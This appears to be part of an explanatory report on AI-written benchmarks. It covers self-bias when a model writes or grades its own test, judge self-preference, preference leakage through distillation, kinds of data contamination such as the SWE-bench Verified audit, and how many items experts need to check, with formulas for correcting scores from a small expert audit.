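If a model scores 80% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 64%, its relative score is 1.25. If it scores 69% on a human-written benchmark, where they average 60%, its relative score there is 1.15. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, or a tenth of an average model's score.

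Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. The researchers compared the results with those from two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

They then tried to isolate each source:

- For wording, the generator rephrased human-written questions, and the human-written answers stayed the same.
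- For the choice of questions, the generator wrote them, and OpenAI's o3-mini rephrased and answered them in place of human annotators.
- For mistakes in the key, the generator answered human-written questions, and its answers became the key.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Mistakes in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
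| All sources, on the model's own benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Mistakes in the answer key contribute most to self-bias in both subjects. The paper puts their contribution at 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, but these are shares of the sum of the three separate effects, which is larger than the observed self-bias. The experiment on the key used human-written questions. A generator might make fewer mistakes on questions it chose itself, so the key might matter less on a real model-written benchmark.

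### Why some models seem to lose

Some models in the same study did relatively worse on most or all of the model-written benchmarks than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that these models had probably trained on the human-written questions or close copies of them. A statistical test called ConStat found signs of contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and four for language understanding, and these were the models that consistently did relatively worse on the model-written benchmarks.

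Contamination could hide self-bias. Suppose a model's true relative score is 1.10, but it scores 1.18 on its own benchmark and 1.20 on a human-written benchmark that it has partly memorised. The formula gives a self-bias of −0.02, although writing its own benchmark raised the model's score by 0.08.

The explanation is plausible, but ConStat is not an independent check of it. ConStat uses a model's results on synthetic benchmarks to predict its score on the human-written one, then checks whether the actual score is higher. It could therefore also flag a model that the synthetic questions put at a disadvantage for some other reason. More broadly, self-bias is defined relative to an independent test, and a famous human-written benchmark may not be one.

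### Pooling several generators

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, uses several generators so that their biases partly cancel:

1. Each generator suggests topics and other features that the questions should cover, then makes its own final list from everyone's suggestions.
2. After the generators have written their questions, a randomly chosen generator rephrases each one.
3. All the generators answer each question, and the one that wrote it reconsiders its answer after seeing the others.
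4. The method combines the benchmarks, taking more questions from those whose results agree best with the combined results. Each change in the shares alters the combined results, so it repeats the calculation until the shares settle.

The table shows self-bias at each stage and, in brackets, the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks. The first row differs slightly from the earlier figures because the researchers averaged over many random selections of generators and reference models.

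| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| Steps 1 to 3, then equal shares from each generator | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
| All four steps | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

Most of the improvement comes from pooling, since each generator in an equal pool of seven writes only a seventh of the test instead of all of it. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without the more elaborate calculation of shares. With all four steps, increasing the number of generators from three to seven reduced self-bias from 0.030 to 0.005. The full method uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

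Reconsidering the answers had surprisingly little effect by itself. In mathematics it reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.111, although mistakes in the answer key were supposed to be the main cause. Reconsidering probably didn't correct enough of them. By o3-mini's count, the share of right answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini it fell slightly.

Pooling works only to the extent that the generators' biases differ. If most of them make the same mistake, as accurate models tend to, they will confirm it in step 3, and step 4 may give more weight to the benchmarks that contain it. A model outside the pool is also at a small disadvantage because the test includes none of its own questions. The researchers suspect that some of the models had already seen the human-written benchmarks used for the correlations in the table.

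### When a model writes the texts and grades the answers

A translation has no single right answer, so the model that writes a translation benchmark can't gain from a faulty answer key, but it can gain if it also grades the translations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 short texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written each text graded its translations.

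Averaged over the four languages, each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude's average rank, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, was 1.12 on its own benchmark, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's. The researchers define self-bias as the difference between a model's rank on its own benchmark and its average rank on the other two. Claude averaged 1.67 on the other two, so its self-bias was 0.55 of a place in its own favour.

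They also tested the two roles separately. They scored the translations with an independent program, MetricX-QE, to isolate the effect of the texts, and had the models grade translations of human-written texts to isolate the effect of grading.

| Places gained, on average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model grades the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
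| Model does both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. Doing both gave every model a significantly larger advantage than only writing the texts, but for Gemini and GPT, grading alone gave a larger advantage than doing both. The grading test used different texts, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but only Claude's figures look much like the sum of two effects.

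Using the other models' benchmarks as the standard can also make an unbiased model appear to favour itself. If three models are equally good, fair benchmarks from Gemini and Claude would give each model an average rank of 2. Suppose GPT's benchmark is biased and ranks GPT first and the other two at 2.5. Gemini then ranks 2 on its own benchmark and an average of 2.25 on the others', so it appears to favour itself by a quarter of a place. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures relative preference, not distance from the truth. The MetricX-QE results are better evidence on this point because none of the three models did the scoring.

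Part of Gemini's advantage on its own benchmark came from how it handled faults in its own writing. Gemini got stuck repeating phrases in 22.3% of its Bemba and Aymara texts. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, it repeated a single word dozens of times, but when translating the text it replaced the repetition with a sensible phrase about "various other activities". On the faulty Bemba texts, 81% of Gemini's translations kept some of the repetition, compared with 95% of Claude's.

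When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no model gained more than 0.15 of a place. Xu and colleagues think this is because the models write varied English, with fewer habits that distinguish them. Gemini also showed no self-bias in Kurdish, which has more training text than the other three languages. On a separate test with general chatbot questions, the researchers report little self-bias in English and Korean and much more in the less common languages. Gemini fits that pattern, but GPT gained about 0.2 of a place in English, Korean and Bemba alike, so writing in a major language does not reliably prevent self-bias.

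More varied source texts somewhat reduce a model's advantage on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 texts least similar to the rest of a model's writing with 50 random ones. With the independent scorer, using the less similar texts reduced Gemini's advantage from 0.21 to 0.17 of a place and GPT's from 0.24 to 0.20, and eliminated Claude's, which was small. Varied texts don't correct a model's bias as a grader, though. When the models also graded the translations, Gemini's advantage fell from 0.34 to 0.25, but Claude's and GPT's barely changed.

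Self-bias matters less when the models being compared differ greatly in quality and none of them wrote the test. On Bemba, the open models Gemma, Mistral and Qwen ranked in the same order on all three generators' benchmarks. A company could have used any of these benchmarks to choose among those three models, but not to choose between Gemini, GPT and Claude.

### Better answers or a biased judge?

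Judge self-preference is the tendency of a model used as a grader to score its own outputs too highly. A model that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because they may be better. Comparing its choices with known right answers helps show whether it is biased, since a biased judge will sometimes choose its own wrong answer over another model's right one.

Even this can be misleading, because a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a control that replaces the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often as it chose its own, the cause is poor judgement rather than self-preference.

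On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same chance, so it was a poor judge but did not favour itself. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance and other models' about 42%, so about 23 percentage points came from self-preference, though it had only 58 wrong answers to test. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it was about 18 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

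Across 37,448 comparisons that repeated four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was strongest in some of the larger models, including several from the Qwen family. Asking a judge to reason step by step before deciding did not reliably help. The average is reassuring about judges in general, but a developer can't assume it applies to their particular judge.

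Judges also react to labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections in a task with no right answer. The models saw no written text, so writing style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Removing names from answers is therefore worthwhile, though a judge may still recognise its own writing style.

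Using a different model as the judge is only a partial solution, because judges also favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this bias, and it was greater with smaller judges.

A judge that scores strictly can still be biased towards its own company's model. In *IGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google's best image model 0.89, while judges from two other companies gave it 0.91 and 0.92. The researchers take the lower score as a sign that Gemini doesn't favour Google. But Gemini gave the nearest competitor only 0.62, compared with 0.73 and 0.69 from the others, so Google's lead was largest with the Google judge. Even so, the three judges ranked the ten image models in nearly the same order.

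### Newer models and their relatives

The clearest recent test changes only the model that generates the benchmark. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations with a chatbot and insert one flaw into one conversation of each pair. The models under test had to identify the better conversation and the flaw's location and type. The researchers then repeated the process with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator and the same prompts and checks.

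When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh among 21 models, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.979), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The second set had only 107 usable pairs and no human check, so the exact places are uncertain, but each generator ranked higher on the set it wrote, as self-bias would predict.

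The researchers' instructions set the right answer before the generators wrote anything, so they weren't simply repeating mistakes from their own answer keys. The generators may have benefited from their own idea of what an evasive or disorganised reply, for instance, looks like.

In *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) also tried to keep the generators' mistakes out of the answer key. The benchmark has 3,266 questions about wine, with answers taken from sources such as government registries, scientific journals and Wikipedia. Five models from different companies wrote questions from this material, and some questions came from fixed templates. Khudov then compared each model's accuracy on questions written by its own model family with its accuracy on all the others.

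Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions that Claude Opus 4.7 had written. One of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote none of the questions, so the advantage seems to extend to other models from the same developer. OpenAI's models showed no difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on Google's questions.

The questions written by Google's model were harder for every model, so Google's result doesn't mean that its models were bad at their own questions. If all models score eight points lower on a set of questions, a Google model that does the same has neither gained nor lost because Google's model wrote them. Claude's questions, by contrast, were easier only for Anthropic's models. Khudov attributes this to traces of Claude's style that rephrasing did not remove. This is one project by one author, but it suggests that accurate sources don't remove self-bias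 completely.

Using several generators limited the effect on total scores. Claude wrote 19% of the questions, so an advantage of 9 or 10 points on those adds just under two points to an Anthropic model's total. That could still change the order of the best four models, which were within about three points of one another.

A benchmark can favour models related to its generator because they may share the generator's style or mistakes. A model from another company may also benefit if it was trained on the generator's output, a problem known as preference leakage.

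### Benchmarks with no clear self-bias

Other recent projects looked for an advantage and found little. In *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about motives, models from the generator's family scored higher overall. But their lead was not reliably larger on tasks the generator had written than on tasks it was less likely to have influenced, so these models seem to have been better in general. This comparison is more informative than the overall scores, though a test with few model families could miss a small advantage.

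*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families each generate a version of the same reasoning test. Its measure of family advantage was close to zero, and no family's models scored highest on the version that family generated. The second result is weak evidence against favouritism, since a model can gain several points from writing a test and still come second.

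Several studies also find that the choice of generator has little effect on how models rank. *DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to write 684 candidate problems each, and the rankings from the three sets had correlations of at least 0.91. But Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.917 between their two rankings of all 21 models, even though one generator had moved five places and the other eight. A high correlation can therefore hide a large advantage for the model that wrote the test.

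Generated and human-written benchmarks can also agree. *SHELF* (2026) cites work by Majurski and Matuszek in which questions generated from real documents reproduced the rankings from human-written benchmarks. It also cites Gill and colleagues, who had a model write new versions of two reading tests and found that the new questions met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the originals. If a test is easier for every model by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the scores can't be compared with those on the original.

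### Giving the generator less to decide

Developers can also limit what the generator controls. For *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about body movements in videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in fixed question templates. Both the right answers and the wrong options came from existing annotations of the videos, following the researchers' rules. Gemini therefore couldn't write its own mistakes into the answer key and had little freedom over the wording.

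The researchers also had Gemini and three other models try to answer the questions without the video, and removed any question that Gemini and at least one of the others got right. This removes some of the questions that Gemini could answer from familiar wording alone, but keeps those that only Gemini could guess. Templates suit questions about which arm a person raised much better than they suit dilemmas in medical law.

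When a benchmark needs freely written questions, developers can at least detect self-bias by having several models write questions and several models answer them all. *BenchBench* (Zheng and Liu, 2026) reports its results this way, with one score for each pair of writer and answerer. A developer can estimate a model's self-bias from these scores by taking its score on its own questions, subtracting its usual score, and adjusting for how much easier or harder those questions are for the other models.

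## Do AI-written benchmarks leak?

AI-written benchmarks leak in the same ways as human-written ones, and the training of the model that writes them adds other ways. Writing new questions for every test prevents models from memorising the exact items. But the new questions can be easier than the old ones, and models trained on earlier versions may still have an advantage.

People use "leakage" for at least four different faults. Suppose a hospital has a model write a test on its consent policy:

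- The generator may reproduce test material it memorised. Asked for a question about consent, it lightly rewords one from an old medical exam.
- The generator may use knowledge from its training instead of the source text. The policy lets patients consent from the age of 14, but the model has read more about places where the age is 16, and writes 16 into the answer key. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, the preprint that introduced MedLaw, calls this pretraining leakage.
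- Published items may enter later training data. The hospital posts the test online, and next year's models train on it. This is contamination.
- A tested model may have trained on the generator's outputs. A company built its chatbot from the generator's answers, so the chatbot shares some of the generator's habits and mistakes.

### Old questions in new words

When a generator rewords a well-known question, a model that memorised the original may recognise it. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of new questions and 95% of those it has memorised. If 20 of 100 supposedly new questions are rewordings of memorised ones, the model will score about 67% instead of 60%.

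A generator won't necessarily reproduce the questions in an existing test, even when it works from the same material as the test's writers. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions from the Wikipedia passages behind two reading tests, DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA, which is about negation. They checked whether the new questions were paraphrases of the human-written ones and found that they were not.

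Filtering AI-written questions can leave a set that is more similar to existing benchmarks. In *InfoSynth* (2026), a model wrote new programming problems based on existing benchmarks, and the problems that survived filtering were less novel than the full set. The researchers attribute this to memorisation, because models find unfamiliar problems harder to solve. A filter that keeps only the problems a model can solve will therefore tend to keep familiar ones.

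Developers can look for copies by comparing new questions with existing tests and reading the closest pairs. They won't find a copy if the generator learned the question from a test they don't have.

### What MedLaw's safeguard prevents

MedLaw tried to minimise pretraining leakage by having GPT-4 write the questions from legal excerpts. The paper acknowledges that some outside knowledge could still have got in, because models don't always follow instructions exactly.

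The safeguard is sensible, since a model that can read the rule has less need to remember one. But the researchers did not measure how well it worked. In a fifth of the ratings, the law students thought a question did not reflect its source text. Outside knowledge or careless use of the excerpt could explain this.

One test is to have GPT-4 write the dilemmas and answers again without the excerpt. If they are the same, the excerpt probably contributed little. This test can't show which source the model used when its training and the excerpt agree. A stronger test would alter the excerpt, for example by changing an age limit from 14 to 15, and check whether the answer key changes too.

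Developers can also filter out questions that need outside knowledge. Gill and colleagues added such a filter for DROP after adding several other filters. All 16 questions in their next small sample followed the guidelines, but only about 89% did in a larger sample.

Keeping outside knowledge out can also cause mistakes, as in MedLaw's organ-donation question, where a fuller excerpt would have supplied the missing rule.

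The safeguard does less to prevent the other faults. An excerpt determines the rule a question tests but not the story, so GPT-4 could still attach an Austrian rule to a dilemma it had memorized from an ethics course. The safeguard also can't prevent later models from being trained on the published questions, or remove the advantage of a model trained on GPT-4's answers. Some of the tested models may have been trained on the same law book, but this is acceptable because the test is supposed to reward knowledge of the law.

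### Searching the training data

Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also appear in a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, searched all its data for items from 208 benchmarks. It looked for matching strings of eight tokens (words or parts of words) and gave more weight to rare ones. It then removed the documents that matched the 18 benchmarks for which it reports results. Even in the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched.

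Even a low rate of leakage can raise benchmark scores substantially. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They estimated that these occur naturally at a rate of about 4 in 10,000. When they trained three models on data with artificial duplicates at that rate, scores on a reasoning test called MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points, even on questions that had no duplicates in the data. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment doesn't show that published MuSR scores have been affected.

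Searching for shared words misses nearly all semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of benchmark problems in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and tried several developers' methods for removing them. No single method removed more than 6.5%. By their count, the data contained a semantic duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and of 76% of problems in a harder set from the contest site CodeForces. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, although Olmo's developers had searched for contamination. The developers have since fixed this.

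The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code probably contains many such functions. A model that learned to write one from that code has learned some programming. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that the gains from semantic duplicates mostly didn't carry over to related tests, so the models had learned the benchmark rather than the skill. But two of their three comparison tests were weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on one, and the other compared logic puzzles with science questions.

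Overlap searches also raise false alarms. For *MedLLM* (2026), a small medical model, a search for shared strings of 20 words flagged 22 passages, but all contained only common biomedical phrases. Its researchers add that such a search can't show whether a model has learned the answers in another form. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions and fragments of solutions can remain in the data after developers remove every exact copy.

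### Checking a model from outside

Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

Researchers can check whether a benchmark's questions are online. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) searched the web for questions from two 2023 exams. It found close matches much more often for LEK, which everyone who wants to practise medicine in Poland must take, than for PES. The matches show only that a model could have read the questions. Some may have come from earlier exams, because LEK repeats questions from year to year.

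Another method is to give a model the start of an item and see how closely it reproduces the rest. *MedHal* (2025), an AI-written set of medical statements, used this test and compared the results with those for datasets released after the models' training. The comparison is especially important for AI-written text, because a model related to the generator might write so similarly that it completes an item accurately without having seen it.

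Researchers can also check for contamination by rewording the questions. If a model's score drops, it had probably memorised the original wording. But this check can miss models that trained on paraphrases, because they could do equally well on both versions. In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded duplicates raised MuSR scores by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did.

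The remaining option is to write new questions and compare scores on the old and new sets. If the two sets are equally difficult, a large drop on the new set suggests contamination. But when Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on duplicates of half of MuSR, its accuracy rose just as much on the other half. New questions written by the same method as the published ones may therefore give the same inflated scores, and the comparison would miss the contamination.

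### Models that learned from the generator

Many developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the stronger model later writes a benchmark, its mistakes in the answer key are more likely to match the mistakes of models trained on its outputs.

Distillation can also pass on knowledge of existing tests. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model on benchmark items and then trained student models on its outputs for unrelated tasks. Knowledge of the benchmark could reach a student even when those outputs were meaningless sequences of numbers. The student's training data contained no test items, so searching it would not reveal the leak.

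If a model also grades the answers, it may favour models trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this effect when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same, when one derives from the other, and when both belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that they were less likely to have already learned from other AI models. The trained models answered questions from two human-preference benchmarks, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama compared their answers in pairs.

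The preference leakage score shows how much two judges, A and B, favour their own students. For A, the calculation is:

A's excess = (win rate A gives its own student − average win rate A and B give that student) ÷ that average

The preference leakage score is the average of the two judges' excesses. If GPT-4o picks its own student 60% of the time and Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's excess is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%. If Gemini favours its own student to the same extent, the score is 20%.

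| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. The score measures how much two judges disagree, not how far either is from a fair verdict. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its own student, or that the two have similar preferences and make the same misjudgements. Some of the disagreement with Gemini could also reflect a different but reasonable standard for a good answer.

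The effect was larger when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the training data. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score was 23.6% when the judge had written the data and about 20% when a student of the judge had written it for a new student. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the model that wrote the data, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for more distant relatives. Mixing in data from people or other models reduced the effect, but there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

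The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer won't reveal the problem. However, a small classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which model had taught a student. Style seems to be part of the cause, since rewriting answers to remove it reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in a separate test against human judgements, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked best, cutting the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

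Preference leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. MedLaw should therefore mostly avoid it, because its multiple-choice answers are scored against a fixed key. An AI-written benchmark with essay questions would still have the problem. Using a different company's model as the judge helps only if the tested models did not also learn from that model.

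### Are fresh questions as hard as the old ones?

A newly written test can't be in the training data of existing models. People could write new questions for each test, but this is slow and expensive. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) generated tests from documents supplied by the user, and an average run with GPT-4.1 cost about $16. They compared these tests with human-written questions from 12 datasets. Models ranked in a similar order on both (a correlation of 0.91), though they scored slightly higher on the AI-written questions.

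They also wrote tests from three recent documents, two of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The models can't have memorised facts first published in those two, and they had to answer without seeing the documents. A good score on those tests must therefore come from general knowledge of the field or from guessing well. That may be useful to measure, but it can't show whether a model has learned a particular body of law.

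Gill and colleagues found a much larger change in difficulty when they compared original and regenerated questions.

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, new | DROP, original | DROP, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (generator) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

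The CondaQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference. Every model did better on the new questions. On DROP, scores were 17 to 24 points higher on the new version, but the models stayed in the same order. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first, so the new version could not replace the old one even for ranking models.

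The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Gill and colleagues kept a new question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on it, which probably removed some hard ones. They also acknowledge that the original DROP scores look low, although they ruled out a bug. Even so, the new questions were less demanding, although NLP researchers often preferred them for following the guidelines.

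A change in difficulty makes scores from different years hard to compare. If the best score rises from 70% on last year's test to 80% on this year's, but several unchanged models gain eight points on average, the real improvement is probably closer to two points. Developers should therefore run some older models on both versions and adjust for the change in their scores. The adjustment will be wrong if the older models had memorised last year's questions, because their scores will then rise less than they should on the new test, making it look harder than it is.

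### How a human-sourced benchmark leaked

SWE-bench Verified shows that human authorship doesn't prevent leakage. Its 500 programming problems come from real bug reports in public software projects, and the correct fixes are public too. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three experts had separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommends that developers stop reporting scores on it.

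OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorised details. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the correct fixes, so it could have given away hints, but a second model checked for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI does not report what share of the problems the models had memorised, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised scores.

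OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with the exact name "get_annotation". Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

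The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, so it can't be compared with error rates in random samples of AI-written questions. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A model with no memory of the original fixes would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

Contamination matters more when tests require details that the problem description leaves unclear. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A better programmer who didn't know about the setting would probably have failed.

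Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also advised developers to put passwords on published test files and to filter their training data for canary strings, unusual markers that identify test material. These measures would help AI-written benchmarks just as much, though neither would catch a paraphrase posted without the marker.

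## How much expert checking does an AI-written benchmark need?

Experts can check a few hundred random items to estimate how many answers in an AI-written benchmark are wrong, however large the benchmark is. Developers can also use those items to correct a model's score. Deciding which of two models with close scores is better can take more checking, because a few wrong answers that favour one of them can reverse their order. How carefully the experts check matters at least as much as how many items they check. Recent audits of two well-known benchmarks made from human work found errors in roughly a third or more of the items.

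### What a random sample can show

In 17 of the 30 ratings of MedLaw questions (57%), a law student thought the answer was not wrong. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 39% to 73% (Wilson method).

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the ratings as independent. The ratings covered only 12 questions, and students who read the same flawed question will often all object to it. If students always agreed about each question, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the interval would be about 31% to 80%. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* also doesn't explain how the researchers picked the 12 questions, only that they assigned them to students at random. If they picked good examples, no formula can correct the resulting bias.

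Developers can work out in advance how many items experts need to check. If e is the error rate they expect and m is the margin of error they will accept, then for 95% confidence:

Items to check = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) ÷ m²

| Expected error rate | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 138 | 864 | 3,457 |
| 40% | 369 | 2,305 | 9,220 |

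Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. The size of the benchmark hardly matters unless the benchmark is small. For the 24,500 AI-risk questions from the project by Perez and colleagues, the required sample falls only from 456 to 448. For a test with 171 questions, like MedLaw, it falls to 125, so the experts might as well check them all. Checking 5% of the items is therefore a poor rule, since it would mean 1,225 questions in the first case and nine in the second.

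If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, experts who check 60 random items have about a 5% chance of finding no errors (0.95^60). Checking 60 items without finding an error therefore can't rule out an error rate just under 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 items without an error.

These numbers hold only if the experts notice every error. If they notice only half, they will estimate a 10% error rate as 5%, and checking more items will make them more confident in the wrong figure. But careful checking is slow. Clinicians typically spent 29 minutes per question for Recchia and colleagues. At that rate, one clinician would need about 220 hours to check 456 questions, and a second opinion on each would double the time.

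### Correcting a score with a small audit

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions from a machine. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data such as protein structures, but it also works for benchmarks. The AI-written answer key supplies a cheap mark for every item, and experts supply a trusted mark for a random sample. For each model:

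Corrected score = AI-key score on unchecked items − (AI-key score on checked items − expert-key score on checked items)

Suppose a benchmark has 2,200 items and experts check 200. A model scores 88% on the 2,000 unchecked items and 86% on the checked ones when graded with the AI's answer key. It scores 81% on the checked items when graded with the experts' key. The AI's key overstated the score on the checked items by five points, so the model's estimated accuracy is 88 − (86 − 81) = 83%.

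The checked items were probably slightly harder than the others, since the model scored two points lower on them when both sets were graded with the same AI key. The method adjusts for this, so the estimate is higher than the experts' 81%.

The margin of error depends on how often the two keys give different marks:

Margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the difference in marks ÷ checked items + variance of the AI-key marks ÷ unchecked items)

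Suppose that, in the example, the experts' key changed 14 of the model's marks from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The corrected score is then 83%, give or take 4.3 points. The experts' marks alone would give 81%, give or take 5.4 points, and experts would have to check about 314 items to reduce that margin to 4.3. The AI's key alone would give 88%, give or take only 1.4 points, but that score is probably several points too high.

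Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this formula for averages is the difference estimator, an old method from survey statistics. Their work extends the idea to many other quantities and requires no assumptions about how the machine makes its predictions. A bad answer key widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the corrected score.

The basic method also assumes that the checked and unchecked items are random draws from the same collection, so experts can't just check the first 200 or the ones that look suspicious. The AI's key must also be independent of the sample. If a developer uses the experts' 200 answers to improve the generator's prompt and then measures the remaining errors on the same 200 items, the correction will probably be too small.

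The experts' answers must also be right, because the method treats them as the truth. This would be a problem for MedLaw, where students often found the right answer ambiguous. Developers would have to remove such questions or decide how to mark them before calculating a correction.

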